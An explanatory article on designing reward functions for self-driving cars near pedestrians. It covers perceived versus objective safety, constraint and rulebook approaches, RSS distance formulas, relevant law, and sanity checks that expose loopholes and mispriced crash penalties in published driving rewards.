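# Specifying reward functions for autonomous driving near pedestrians when safety preferences are unknown

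## What a reward function is and why the feeling of safety is missing from it

A reward function is a formula that scores each step of a self-driving vehicle's behaviour. Engineers write one when they want a computer to work out how to drive, instead of writing a rule for every situation. An optimisation program then looks for the behaviour with the highest total score. It may do this over many practice drives in simulation, as in reinforcement learning, or on the road, where a planner compares possible manoeuvres for the next few seconds and picks the one that scores highest. Either way, if the formula omits a consideration, the vehicle's behaviour will satisfy it only by luck.

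Reward functions for driving usually account for the need to avoid hitting pedestrians. But a person at the kerb also cares how fast the car approaches, how close it comes, and how soon it visibly slows down. Designers do not know these preferences in enough detail to use them, and the pedestrian may not be able to state them.

### Rewards, returns and weights

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, and Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, apply it to cars. They treat a drive as a series of short time steps. At each step the vehicle is in a state s (its own position and speed, and those of everybody nearby), takes an action a, such as braking a little harder, and arrives in a next state s′. The reward function R turns those three into one number. The whole sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and the sum of the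 rewards along it is the return, G:

G = Σ R(s, a, s′)

A policy is the rule by which the vehicle picks an action in each state. A vehicle following one policy will meet different traffic on different days, so Knox and colleagues score the policy by its expected return, which is the average of G over the trajectories it produces. Training changes the policy to raise this average.

Engineers who work on motion planning or control theory more often use the term cost function, and their programs minimize the total cost. A cost is a reward multiplied by −1, so the trajectory with the lowest cost also has the highest return, and any flaw in a reward function is also present in the matching cost function.

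Inside R there are usually several features, which are measurable quantities such as speed, distance to a pedestrian or time elapsed. Each feature has a weight, the number that says how much it counts against the others:

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

A weight works as an exchange rate. If the reward function subtracts 1 point for each second of delay and 3 for each episode of hard braking, the best policy will accept up to three seconds of delay to avoid one episode. Changing the 3 to a 1 makes the car drive differently, even with the same sensors and brakes on the same street.

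*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Comfort refers to the passengers, and no category covers how a pedestrian feels as the car approaches. The prevailing industry standard for comfort assesses the vibration that reaches a passenger's spine, and the rewards in the review mostly approximate comfort through acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and smooth steering.

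### Being safe and feeling safe

Objective safety is the actual probability and severity of harm. Perceived safety is how safe a person feels in an encounter, regardless of the actual risk. *Instrument for the assessment of road user automated vehicle acceptance* (2023), which develops a standard questionnaire, makes the same distinction and notes that researchers have commonly studied objective safety in simulation, using crashes per distance driven and safety-critical manoeuvres.

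The crash figures for at least one operator look good. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, estimates from data to the end of 2025 that its cars have 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 of Waymo's more serious crashes and found them consistent with the company's safety claims, though it too relied on reports that Waymo had filed.

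In late August 2026, a two-year-old fell on a crossing in San Francisco and a Waymo car stopped within 13 feet (4 m) of her. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports her father's statement that the car nearly ran her over and Waymo's statement that it would not have hit her. Both may be sincere and even correct, since a car can be fully in control of its stopping distance and still terrify a parent. Because nobody was hurt, a count of pedestrian injuries would not include the incident.

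Ye, Che and colleagues (2026) found the same split in a laboratory study, *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads*. They put 54 people in virtual reality at the edge of a two-lane road without signals, where the nearer vehicles were either automated trucks or automated cars. The trucks raised felt risk in the near lane by about 3 points, in ratings that ran as high as 10. Yet the safety margin in that lane, measured by comparing the braking needed to avoid contact with the vehicle's actual braking, was larger with trucks. Ye and colleagues suggest that frightened people chose their moment more carefully, so that fear produced part of the margin. They do not conclude that trucks are safer. The statistical support is modest (p = 0.034), but the direction makes sense.

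In the same experiment, warnings also affected the two kinds of safety differently. In the most dangerous scenario, with a truck, rain and a hidden car that did not yield, a warning sound made people feel more at risk without significantly changing their margins or how they crossed. Of the three warnings tested, only the one that projected information onto the road came with both more felt risk and better margins.

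People can also feel safe when they are in danger, and the consequences of that are worse. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) had 60 people cross a simulated street in front of an automated car with a light band that came on when it was yielding. Over the first 36 trials, each person saw the light eighteen times, and the car stopped every time. On the next trial, the light came on but the car drove straight through at about 48 km/h. About 35% of the participants walked onto the road, and the simulated car hit a few of them. Immediately afterwards, participants accurately rated the risk at roughly 8 or 9 out of 10, but by then some had already stepped into the road. The experimenters had explained the light beforehand, so some of this trust was taught, and people on an ordinary street might not notice such a light.

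*Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019) distinguishes calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do, from overtrust, which exceeds it, and distrust, which falls short of it. In the paper's virtual-reality study, participants started with very high trust, lost much of it after one wrong signal and regained it within a few trials. This result is tentative because the study had only 18 participants, nine of whom saw the wrong signal. It is consistent with University of Michigan's *How can pedestrians trust autonomous vehicles*, which describes work in which pedestrians with higher trust jaywalked more, passed closer to the cars and looked at them less.

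So a designer cannot use the feeling of safety as a proxy for safety, or try to maximize it. If the reward depended only on how reassured pedestrians felt, a car could earn it by showing them a friendly light without stopping.

### A car 40 metres from a crossing

An example shows what the missing term does. A car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) is 40 m from a crossing that has no traffic signal, and a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb. Under either of two policies, the car will stop at the line and let the pedestrian cross, but the policies differ in when it starts to brake. One brakes at once, while the other keeps its speed for 25 m and brakes over the last 15 m.

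Stopping from speed v within distance d takes a steady deceleration of v²/(2d) and a time of 2d/v. The time to collision is the time until contact if both parties keep their current speed and direction. Here it is the time to reach the line, as if the pedestrian were about to step out, so it equals the remaining distance divided by the current speed.

| | Brakes at once | Brakes 15 m out |
|---|---|---|
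| Deceleration | 1.25 m/s² | 3.3 m/s² |
| Time to collision when braking starts | 4 s | 1.5 s |
| Time to reach the line | 8 s | 5.5 s |
| Collision | none | none |

Both stops are ordinary. The yielding cars in the Kaleefathullah experiment slowed at 2.24 and 2.99 m/s² from a somewhat higher speed. The late braker slows a little harder than either of them, and the early braker much more gently.

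Suppose the reward is −1 for every second of travel and −1,000 for a collision. The early braker has a return of −8 at the line and the late braker −5.5. The late braker's return is 2.5 higher, so a learning program would move towards braking late. Raising the collision penalty to a million would not change either return, because neither car collides. Abouelazm and colleagues describe the general limitation that a penalty applied only to collisions gives a near miss the same score as a comfortable pass.

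On a real street the late braker also has less room for a wet surface or a child who falls, so its objective risk is somewhat higher. The example sets that aside and assumes that both cars always stop in time, which leaves the pedestrian's experience as the only thing to set against the 2.5 seconds. Write D for how unpleasant an approach is and w for its weight. The early braker has the higher return only if

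w × (D_late − D_early) > 2.5

The designer knows everything in the comparison except how to compute D from features the car can measure and what value to give w, the number of seconds of travel time worth adding to spare someone one unit of fright.

Time to collision can fail completely as D in this example, although Abouelazm and colleagues recommend a term of that sort alongside the collision penalty. While braking evenly to a stop, a car has a time to collision equal to half its remaining braking time. Both cars therefore spend exactly their last 3 seconds below 1.5 s, and a penalty that starts at 1.5 s subtracts the same amount from each. A pedestrian would probably notice a difference between them, because when the penalty begins the early braker is moving at under 4 m/s and the late braker is still moving at 10 m/s.

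### Why the designer cannot simply fill in the number

No table of such weights exists. Crash statistics do not contain them, since the encounters in question end without a crash. Research on how safe automated cars feel has mainly asked the people inside them, according to *Instrument for the assessment of road user automated vehicle acceptance*. In *The Future of Pedestrian-Automated Vehicle Interactions*, Robert (2019) doubts that results from drivers and riders carry over directly to pedestrians, who he notes never consciously chose to subject themselves to the vehicle. The company also gets much less information from pedestrians, because a passenger who dislikes the ride can complain in the app or take another taxi, while someone frightened at a crossing mostly just walks on.

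A designer could guess a value, train the car and see whether its behavior looks right. Knox and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, this is roughly what people do. They found no research on how to measure how well a reward function matches the interests of those it affects, and no documented common practice. The guess would reflect the designer's own sense of safety, and the designer is probably an adult who knows how the braking system works.

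Pedestrians' answers are an imperfect measure of the quantity the designer needs, so asking them is only a partial remedy. In the truck experiment, people reported more risk with trucks and more risk in rain. Their ratings did not show that rain also eliminated the extra margin they had kept from trucks, apparently because reduced braking is hard to see from the kerb. (This interaction, too, only just passes the usual significance threshold, at p = 0.048.) The light-band study adds a problem of timing, because a person about to step out would have given the opposite report on the same car three seconds later. People may also answer the same question inconsistently.

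Even perfect answers would not yield a single number. *Wait or cross?* (2026), which concerns pedestrians and platoons of automated trucks, tabulates earlier studies with conflicting results. In an online survey of 589 people in China, middle-aged respondents and those who perceived more risk were more cautious about crossing, while those who trusted automated vehicles more were more willing to cross. In a virtual-reality experiment with 20 people in Leeds, neither trust nor perceived risk was significantly associated with the decision to cross. The results may differ because the Leeds sample was small, because what people say they would do differs from what they do, or because the studies took place in different countries.

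The effect of automated cars on pedestrian risk seems to vary by place. *Assessment of Latent Pedestrian–Vehicle Interaction Risk Profiles at Midblock Crossing in VR* (2026) compares virtual crossings by people in Toronto and in Newcastle, England. In Newcastle, sessions with only automated cars contained more high-urgency, risky encounters than sessions with only human drivers, but in Toronto there was no significant difference. The study measured conflict margins, not feelings, but a weight that suited pedestrians in one city could easily be wrong for those in the other. Knox and colleagues suggest that ideal reward design might need many reward functions, or one that takes the region and its driving culture as an input.

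The designer therefore has to decide first whose sense of safety counts and what is not a matter of preference. The next steps are to draft a reward function, check it on paper, and gather evidence from experiments, ratings, comparisons, driving records and trained raters. The designer then has to judge how far to trust that evidence and choose how the car should drive while the reward's weights are still uncertain.

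## Deciding whose sense of safety counts and what is not left to preference

Before surveying pedestrians, the designer has to decide what stays fixed whatever people prefer, such as the acceptable risk of collision, the duty to yield and the speed limit. The designer also has to decide whose sense of safety counts in the rest of the reward function, because the passengers, the driver behind and the residents of the street also have an interest in how the car approaches the crossing.

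### Limits instead of weights

In the crossing example, a collision subtracted 1,000 points and each second of travel subtracted 1. A program that maximizes expected return would therefore accept up to an extra 1-in-400 chance of a collision to save the 2.5 seconds that separate the two cars. A higher collision penalty reduces the risk the program will accept for the same time saved, but a large enough time saving can still outweigh it. If a term for pedestrians' feelings were added to the same sum, the program could also accept more collision risk in exchange for making pedestrians feel safer.

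A constraint takes collisions out of the sum. The designer asks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that keep the probability of a collision below a limit, ε:

maximize E[G] subject to P(collision) ≤ ε

No term in G, however heavily weighted, can now offset a breach of the limit. The designer still has to choose ε, which cannot be zero while cars move near people. The constraint also doesn't determine what the car should do when every available trajectory breaks it.

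A strict priority order handles that case better. The car compares two trajectories on the most important rule and considers the next rule only if they tie. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes such a system from the self-driving company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities between them. Each rule gives a trajectory a violation score, where zero means full compliance. The score for a speed limit can be the time the car spends above it. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can no longer avoid someone will at least slow down as much as possible. A car with an obstacle ahead will cross a double white line if that avoids a crash, because the collision rule ranks above the line rule.

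The designer can also give several rules the same rank and merge them into a weighted sum. For the crossing, harm to people would come first, the duty to yield and the speed limit next, and a weighted sum of travel time and the pedestrian's discomfort last. Both cars in the example score zero on every rule above the last rank, so the choice between them still depends on the missing weight between travel time and discomfort.

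The method depends on such ties. If the top rule scored the predicted probability of a collision, two trajectories would almost never tie, and the car would sacrifice any amount of time or comfort to lower that probability by one in a billion. The upper rules must therefore give all acceptable driving a score of exactly zero, which requires someone to define "acceptable".

Censi and colleagues propose learning some lower-priority rules from data, such as how much clearance to leave around an obstacle, so that the car adapts to the local driving culture. They argue that even malicious data could not compromise safety as long as the safety rules take priority. That is true only if those rules describe safety well. If they prohibited only contact, the learned clearance could shrink to a few centimetres.

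### A distance rule and what it assumes about pedestrians

Responsibility-sensitive safety, or RSS, is one attempt to define acceptable driving precisely. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driving technology. They start from the observation that no car on a busy road can guarantee that nobody will hit it. A car can, however, drive so that it never causes a collision, and RSS turns this idea, which comes from the legal duty of care, into formulas. For a car following another, the minimum safe distance is

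d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and u that of the front car. The rear car has a response time ρ, during which it might still accelerate at up to a, and afterwards it brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

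When the gap falls below d, the rear car has to brake at b or harder once the response time is over. Because every dangerous situation starts from a safe one, this response is always enough to keep the rear car from hitting the front car, as long as the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to confirm that no collisions occur, but only for motion along the lane.

A car that must give way at a crossing has to be able to stop before the pedestrian's path, so the last term of the formula drops out. At a speed of 10 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s and a possible acceleration of 2 m/s², the formula gives 20.4 m if the car commits to braking at 4 m/s² or more. The late braker, which starts to slow only at 15 m, then breaks the rule. If the car commits to 8 m/s², the distance is only 12.8 m, and the car may drive at full speed up to the 15 m mark. Whether the late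 braker is allowed therefore depends on the braking rate the car commits to, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to settle such values.

For pedestrians, RSS also depends on who has priority, which it determines from the type of road and any traffic lights. On a residential street, pedestrians have priority. RSS assumes that a person standing there could set off in any direction. With a response time of 0.5 s and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², that person covers only 50 cm before stopping again, so the car has to be able to stay outside a circle of that radius around them. For someone running at 10 km/h, the paper gives a reach of roughly 15 m, although the same arithmetic yields about 5 m.

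Where cars have priority, a car may assume that a person on the pavement will stay there. In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian waits at a red light beside a zebra crossing. A car with a green light may pass at normal speed. It must stop if the pedestrian steps out while there is still room, but it is not responsible if they step out too late for it to stop. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it gives the car no reason to slow down for a nervous person at the kerb, and it works least well for small children, who do not know the rule.

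The rule has social judgments built into it. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) observes that RSS separates assertive from aggressive driving, and that this line depends on what a particular society accepts. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses driving data to learn how road users share the responsibility for avoiding each other. This avoids worst-case assumptions, but a pedestrian may not accept the responsibility that drivers habitually leave to others.

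Censi and colleagues show that a rulebook reproduces the idea behind RSS if it ranks avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding those that others cause. With pedestrians, that order would make the car hit someone who stepped out wrongly rather than have a milder collision that was its fault. A designer who rejects this should rank avoiding harm to any person above avoiding fault.

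### What the law fixes

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The government published a draft for consultation on 17 June 2026, in *Automated vehicles* (2026), and made matching these drivers the minimum standard. This standard is higher than average human driving, since the average includes drunk or distracted drivers. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

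Three of the ten draft principles matter most at a crossing. The vehicle should follow traffic law and the Highway Code. It should improve road safety for all while "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". It should also interact safely with vulnerable road users, which includes being "considerate" around pedestrians, children, older adults and disabled people. "Considerate" is the closest the draft comes to addressing how safe people feel. The government considered a principle on passenger wellbeing but left that to other parts of the regime. The law will not supply a value for ε soon, since the government decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It did so partly because early deployments will be too small to show whether vehicles meet one.

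The United Nations regulation on automated driving systems uses almost the same standard. It requires a system to be no less safe than "a competent and careful human driver", as quoted in *Automated vehicles*. The UN's vehicle standards forum approved the regulation on 24 June 2026, but it is not yet in force (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Member countries have six months to object under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), and the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. A parallel text, the draft Global Technical Regulation, provides that driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision" but sets no quantitative performance requirements (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

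American states write their own rules of the road. Section 21950 of the California Vehicle Code requires drivers to yield to a pedestrian crossing in a marked crosswalk, or in an unmarked one at an intersection, and to slow down as necessary for their safety. It also forbids pedestrians from suddenly leaving the kerb when a car is close enough to be an immediate hazard. Because the driver's duty concerns people who are crossing, it is less clear whether drivers must yield to someone still waiting at the kerb.

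A designer can turn much of this into upper-rank rules, but none of it specifies how far from the line to start braking. A careful and competent driver might well start more than 15 m away, but both cars in the example stay within the speed limit, stop and let the pedestrian cross.

### Passengers, pedestrians and the people behind

Knox and colleagues list the parties with a stake in a driving reward, including passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, nearby pedestrians and cyclists, residents and society at large. The weight of each may differ between vehicles, and even for one vehicle in different contexts. At the crossing, the choice directly affects four groups. The pedestrian would presumably prefer the car to brake at once. If it does, a passenger in a hurry loses 2.5 seconds, while a passenger who dislikes hard braking gets a smoother stop. The driver behind also loses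 2.5 seconds but gets an earlier warning. Residents may like slower traffic but dislike queues.

The conflict over time assumes that the pedestrian waits until the car has stopped. Suppose instead that the pedestrian starts to walk 2 seconds after the car begins to brake, and needs 2.5 seconds to clear the lane. When the lane clears, the early braker is 7.7 m from the line and still moving at 4.4 m/s, so it can hold that speed and cross the line 6.25 seconds after the start. The late braker has to wait at the line until 7 seconds have passed, then pull away from a standstill. Early braking now suits both passenger and pedestrian, and the early braker still crosses sooner as long as the pedestrian takes less than 3.5 seconds to notice the gentler braking. Some of the apparent conflict between passenger and pedestrian may therefore come from pedestrians failing to recognise that a car is yielding.

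Where a real conflict remains, social value orientation offers a way to describe the trade. The term comes from social psychology and measures how much a person values other people's welfare relative to their own. As an angle φ, it combines two utilities:

U = cos φ × U_self + sin φ × U_other

At 0° only the car's own interest counts, at 45° both count equally, and at 90° only the other person's. If U_self is minus the travel time and U_other is minus the unpleasantness D from the previous section, the early braker wins when

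tan φ × (D_late − D_early) > 2.5

The unknown weight w is thus tan φ. If the late approach is 3 units more unpleasant on a 10-point scale, φ has to exceed about 40°. On a 100-point scale the same difference is 30 units, and 5° is enough. The angle can therefore be read as a measure of the car's altruism only after the designer has fixed the units.

Crosato, Wei and colleagues, in *Human-centric Autonomous Driving in an AV-Pedestrian Interactive Environment Using SVO*, built this formula into a reward. Their simulated car had to drive 30 m along a straight road, controlling only its acceleration, while one pedestrian either crossed (nine times in ten) or walked along the pavement. The car's own term gave 30 points for reaching the goal, took away 30 for a collision and added a bonus for speed. The pedestrian's term rewarded walking speed, but only while the pedestrian was crossing in front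 of the car. Crosato and colleagues trained nine policies, at angles from 0° to 80°, and tested each in 100 episodes.

No policy hit the pedestrian. Larger angles generally kept the car farther from the pedestrian and made journeys longer, though the car's behaviour did not change much below 30°. At 80° the car stopped almost immediately, while at 40° it stopped closer to the pedestrian. Around 50° the car hesitated, the pedestrian hesitated in response, and neither took the right of way. Above 60° the average journey became shorter again. A compromise between two interests can serve both badly because the pedestrian cannot tell what the car will do.

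The experiment is more about time than fear. The simulation did not model the pedestrian's feelings, and the car would have earned extra reward if a frightened person had run across the road. The collision penalty is also part of the car's own term, so at 80° it counts for only about a sixth of its full value, while the pedestrian's term counts almost in full. This did no harm in these tests, but it is a good reason to handle collisions with a constraint before making any other trade-offs.

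### Whether a car that always yields invites people to step out

A reward that favours pedestrians may change how they behave. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, analysed the crossing as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way and both lose badly if neither does. The payoffs below are illustrative, not Millard-Ball's. They are the seconds each party loses, with a collision counted as a very large number of seconds.

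| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | pedestrian 0, car −5 | pedestrian −10,000, car −1,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | pedestrian −5, car −5 | pedestrian −5, car 0 |

A pedestrian does best to cross if the car will yield and to wait if it won't, but with human drivers the pedestrian can't be sure which will happen. Let p be the probability that the car keeps going. The expected loss is 10,000p from crossing and 5 from waiting, so crossing is better only when p is below 1 in 2,000. Many human drivers fail to yield more often than that, so people wait. If a car is certain to yield, p is 0, so crossing is always better and the car loses 5 seconds every time. Millard-Ball concludes that pedestrians could act with impunity around such cars. That might favour neighbourhoods built for walking, but it would also make automated cars slow in cities and could discourage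 people from adopting them.

One reply is that at a crossing where the law requires cars to yield, pedestrians who step out are using a right that human drivers often deny them. The original argument is stronger in the middle of a block, but a car there cannot always stop in time. At 10 m/s, with a response time of half a second and braking at 8 m/s², it will still hit somebody who steps out 8 m ahead. Pedestrians who have learned that these cars stop may not know how much distance the cars need, so too much reassurance could lead to injuries, which would matter more than the lost seconds.

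Crosato and colleagues say that other road users exploit over-cautious cars, but they give no field measurements. The light-band experiment and the University of Michigan work on trust also support this claim, but neither shows how people behave on a street after living with such cars for months, and it is hard to say how large the effect would be. The risk of exploitation gives designers a reason to make the car's yielding depend on the place and the room left to stop, but it doesn't give them a good reason to make the car more frightening.

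### Should pedestrians count for more than passengers?

The main argument for giving pedestrians extra weight is consent. Passengers chose the ride, benefit from it and can stop buying it, while pedestrians, as Robert noted, made no such choice. Pedestrians would also suffer nearly all of the physical harm, and the operator has a commercial reason to listen to passengers but not to pedestrians. Without a deliberate correction, the reward function will probably come to favour passengers.

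However, the driver behind and the residents did not agree to the encounter either, so lack of consent does not set pedestrians apart. If five cars are in the queue, the 2.5-second delay adds up to 12.5 seconds, and sparing one person a mild fright has to be worth that much. Most passengers are pedestrians at other times and might accept a balance that treats the two roles alike. Pedestrians could also become less physically safe if slow automated cars lead customers to return to human drivers, at least if Waymo's figures on pedestrian injuries are right and apply to other operators. And if the designer has used constraints, pedestrians' most serious interest, not being hit, is already protected from being traded against delay.

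The consent argument seems to support a limit on how threatening an approach may be, rather than a larger weight on the pedestrian's fear. With any finite weight, the time saved for a long enough queue can outweigh that fear, and the person at the kerb would have to endure a terrifying approach to save strangers time. A designer could rank the limit just below the legal duties and weigh passengers and pedestrians equally within it. The limit would still need a number, in metres, seconds or m/s², and it would have to protect a frightened eighty-year-old as well as the average respondent.

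## Writing a first reward function and testing it on paper

A designer can draft a reward function before consulting any pedestrians. The draft will contain guesses, but arithmetic can expose some of the bad ones before anyone uses it to train a car. Knox and colleagues developed eight tests for this, which they call sanity checks. Failing any of the first four shows a definite fault in the reward function, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

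### A draft for the crossing

The designer lists the outcomes that matter, chooses a feature to measure each one, and combines the features. Even an apparently simple outcome can be hard to measure. If progress towards the destination is measured by the share of the route covered, a taxi that always drops its passenger halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second taxi, so the draft below rewards only arrival.

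| Outcome | Feature | Points |
|---|---|---|
| The passenger arrives | Arrival at the destination | +100 |
| The trip is quick | Each second of delay, compared with a clear road | −1 |
| The car hits nobody | A collision, which ends the trip | −900 |
| The ride is comfortable | Each episode of braking harder than 4 m/s² | −3 |
| Pedestrians can cross | Each stop within 5 m of a crossing that someone is using or waiting to use | +10 |

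A car that stays parked scores 0. Collision avoidance and the duty to yield would be better as fixed rules outside the reward sum, but many published reward functions include a collision term. This draft includes terms for both to show what the checks find.

The last row is there because the other four give the car no reason to yield. Suppose the pedestrian in the crossing example waits until the car has stopped and then takes 2.5 seconds to clear the lane. The car then accelerates at 2 m/s² back to 10 m/s.

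| | Delay | Return without the stop bonus | Return with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives past the pedestrian | 0 s | 0 | 0 |
| Brakes at once | 9 s | −9 | +1 |
| Brakes 15 m out | 6.5 s | −6.5 | +3.5 |

The bonus seems to solve the problem, since both ways of stopping now score higher than driving past.

### Paying for behaviour instead of results

The first check is for unsafe reward shaping. Shaping means adding rewards that hint at how to do a task, usually because the real outcomes are too rare for a program to learn from quickly. Knox and colleagues repeat the standard textbook advice to reward what the designer wants to happen and leave the method to the program. A car that follows the hints too well can do worse at the task itself.

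The stop bonus is a hint of this kind. In the previous section, the car that braked early could let a quick pedestrian cross ahead of it without stopping, which suited both. Under the draft, that car loses about 3 points to delay and gets no bonus. If it makes a needless full stop while the pedestrian is still on the far half of the crossing, it is delayed a few more seconds but gets the 10-point bonus.

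One safe way to shape a reward is to give each state a score, Φ, and add Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the car's reward at every step. Over a trajectory, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving only the last score minus the first. If all trajectories have the same starting score and the same final score, every policy gets the same extra total, and their ranking does not change. Applied to the draft, this method would give the car 10 points for stopping and subtract them when it pulled away. The car would then go back to driving past pedestrians, because the draft contains no real reason to yield and safe shaping cannot add one. The designer should remove the bonus and make yielding a fixed rule.

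### Comparing trajectories and pricing a crash

For the second check, the designer picks two trajectories where people would clearly agree which is better, and sees whether the better one has the higher return. Knox and colleagues compare a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. The draft passes because the crash returns −900 and the parked car returns 0. Without the stop bonus or a rule in its place, the draft would fail on a different pair, because driving past a pedestrian who has priority would score higher than yielding. The check does not help with the two ways of braking, because it needs a ranking that people already agree on.

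The third check measures how much risk the reward function accepts. It finds the probability p of completing a trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p × G(completed) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

For the draft, this is 0 = 100p − 900(1 − p), so p is 0.9. Driving scores higher than staying parked if the car crashes on fewer than one trip in ten. To convert this into distance, Knox and colleagues count the completed trips per crash, p/(1 − p), and add half a trip for the drive that ended in the crash. With 10 km trips, this gives (9 + 0.5) × 10 = 95 km per crash. Nobody would allow a car that crashes this often onto a street, although the draft reward passed the second check.

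A designer who wants at most one crash per million kilometres needs the car to complete about 100,000 trips for each crash, so the crash penalty needs to be about 10 million points.

A penalty of that size can stop the car from learning. Early in training the car crashes often, say on one trip in ten. Each trip then loses about a million points on average, so the program learns to stay parked, and a parked car gathers no experience to learn from. *DriveMind* (2025) reports an extreme version of this in two comparison systems whose rewards contained only penalties, both of which converged to almost zero speed. Another system, which rewarded smooth driving but also had large safety penalties, moved but often drove too cautiously.

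Knox and colleagues reject the usual remedy, a permanently lenient penalty, because the reward is supposed to describe the task, and how much leniency a car needs depends on how well it currently drives. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. With the second approach, the leniency is a form of shaping that is gone by the end of training.

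The large penalty also causes problems after the car has learned to drive well. At one crash per 100,000 trips, it gives the return a standard deviation of about 32,000 points per trip. A program that learned only from total returns would need around 160 million trips to reduce that noise to 2.5 points, the difference between braking early and braking late. The same noise would obscure any term for pedestrians' feelings, which is another reason to limit collisions with a constraint.

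### Loopholes, omissions and three more warnings

The fourth check is for loopholes, ways to earn reward that defeat the purpose of the task. A well-known example is driving in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly. Designers usually find loopholes by watching a trained car, but the draft's loophole can be found on paper. A car that has stopped 5 m from the crossing can roll forward half a metre and stop again, earning another 10 points. Ten of these moves, accelerating and braking at a gentle 1 m/s², would take about 14 seconds and earn 100 points, as much as the entire trip. The pedestrian would probably hesitate while the car kept lurching forward, so the bonus would stay available.

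Knox and colleagues suggest confirming a suspected loophole by changing the observed trajectory just enough to remove the bad behaviour. If the original has the higher return, the reward function encourages the behaviour. Here, a single clean stop earns 10 points and the lurching car earns up to 110, minus any penalty for extra delay.

The fifth check is for missing outcomes. The draft has no term for how the pedestrian feels, how long the pedestrian waits or how abruptly the driver behind has to brake. Knox and colleagues give the example of a passenger who is frightened because the driver brakes later than expected, even though the driver had seen the hazard all along. Late braking frightens a pedestrian at the kerb in the same way, and the pedestrian has less information than the passenger.

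The sixth check is whether two features measure the same outcome, which would give that outcome more weight than the designer intended. For example, a collision penalty and a charge for repairs both count damage to the car.

The seventh concerns the trial-and-error tuning described in the first section. A reward tuned that way may work only with one learning algorithm, one length of training and one set of test roads. Knox and colleagues allow two exceptions. Designers may tune a separate shaping reward this way, and they may correct the main reward when they learn more about their own preferences from a car's behaviour.

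The eighth check is whether the designer has written everything down, including what ends a trip, how long a time step lasts and how much the program discounts future rewards. A penalty of 0.1 per step comes to 1 point per second if steps last 100 milliseconds, but 0.05 points per second if they last 2 seconds.

### What the checks found in published rewards

Knox and colleagues applied their checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020. Thirteen used reward shaping, and two more arguably did. The shaping rewarded cars for staying in the middle of the lane, steering straight or overtaking. One reward function penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

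They studied ten of the papers in detail and could calculate the necessary returns for nine. Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked. One of these came with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that researchers still use widely. By their reconstruction, it gave 1 point per metre and subtracted 0.00002 points for complete collision damage. A car that crashed halfway through a 1 km trip scored 501, against 0 for a parked car. Another of the seven was for a racing video game, where crashes matter less.

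The other two rewards passed this test but failed on risk. The reward for driving through crowds made driving worthwhile even with a collision about every 1 km, and the reward for crossing intersections with blocked views did so even with one about every 0.11 km. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. These distances depend on rough assumptions and very short test routes of 40 m and 20 m, so the comparison with ordinary driving is somewhat harsh. Counted by trip, however, the two rewards still made driving worthwhile with about one collision in 26 trips and one in six, respectively.

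All eight research teams that described how they designed their rewards had used trial and error. This may explain why such poor rewards produced cars that seemed to drive well, since the researchers kept adjusting the rewards until the behaviour looked right. It also means that the good behaviour might not last with a better algorithm, which could find the crashes that the reward function scores more highly.

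### Rewards written since

Later papers have fixed some of these faults. Abouelazm and colleagues found reward functions that penalise near misses or penalise collisions more heavily at higher impact speeds. But most of the papers they reviewed still simply added the terms together, and many others used weights tuned by hand. The only systematic way they found to validate a reward function was the eight manual checks, which they consider impractical for finding loopholes in a domain as complex as driving. They propose searching for faults with software that generates dangerous scenarios.

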